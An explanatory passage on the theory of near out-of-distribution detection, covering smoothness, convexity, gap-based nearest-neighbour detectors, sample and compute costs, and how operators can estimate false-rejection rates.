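The results for smooth densities are the most relevant to near OOD detection, because they don't require a gap between familiar and novel inputs. If the density of familiar inputs can't change abruptly, few of them lie right beside the novel region, so the detector can accept only places where familiar data are dense and still reject few familiar inputs. If instead the density of novel inputs changes smoothly, few of them lie very close to a familiar one, so the detector can accept only inputs within small balls around the training examples.

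Convexity means that every point on a straight line between two familiar inputs is also familiar, so a detector can safely accept anything that lies between its training examples. But if nearly all the familiar inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle, lines between the examples pass through the inside and miss the rest of the edge, so the detector rejects nearly every new familiar input. Requiring a density prevents this, because the data then can't concentrate on an infinitely thin edge.

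When there is a gap τ between familiar and novel inputs, the detector accepts an input if some training example lies within a distance of τ. It never accepts a novel input, because by assumption none can be that close. If τ is 1, a few dozen examples will usually cover familiar inputs that range from 0 to 10, but a range of 0 to 10,000 takes tens of thousands.

The number of examples needed can be far larger in many dimensions. Covering a square ten gaps wide takes roughly 100 examples, and covering a cube of the same width in 768 dimensions could take roughly 10⁷⁶⁸. Real features don't fill such a cube, which is presumably one reason nearest-neighbour detectors work. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that practical detectors succeed because real data have helpful properties and because benchmarks are closer to average cases than to the worst cases that theorems must cover.

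Running the detector takes a manageable but not negligible amount of computation. With ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and 768 features, comparing an input with every stored example takes about 920 million multiplications. A cascade could reduce this by using an approximate search or storing fewer examples, but either could make it reject familiar inputs more often and defer them unnecessarily.

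An operator can measure how often the detector rejects familiar inputs. If it accepts 300 fresh familiar inputs in a row, it almost certainly rejects fewer than 2% of familiar inputs overall. But no amount of familiar data can show that τ is small enough for the detector to reject novel inputs.
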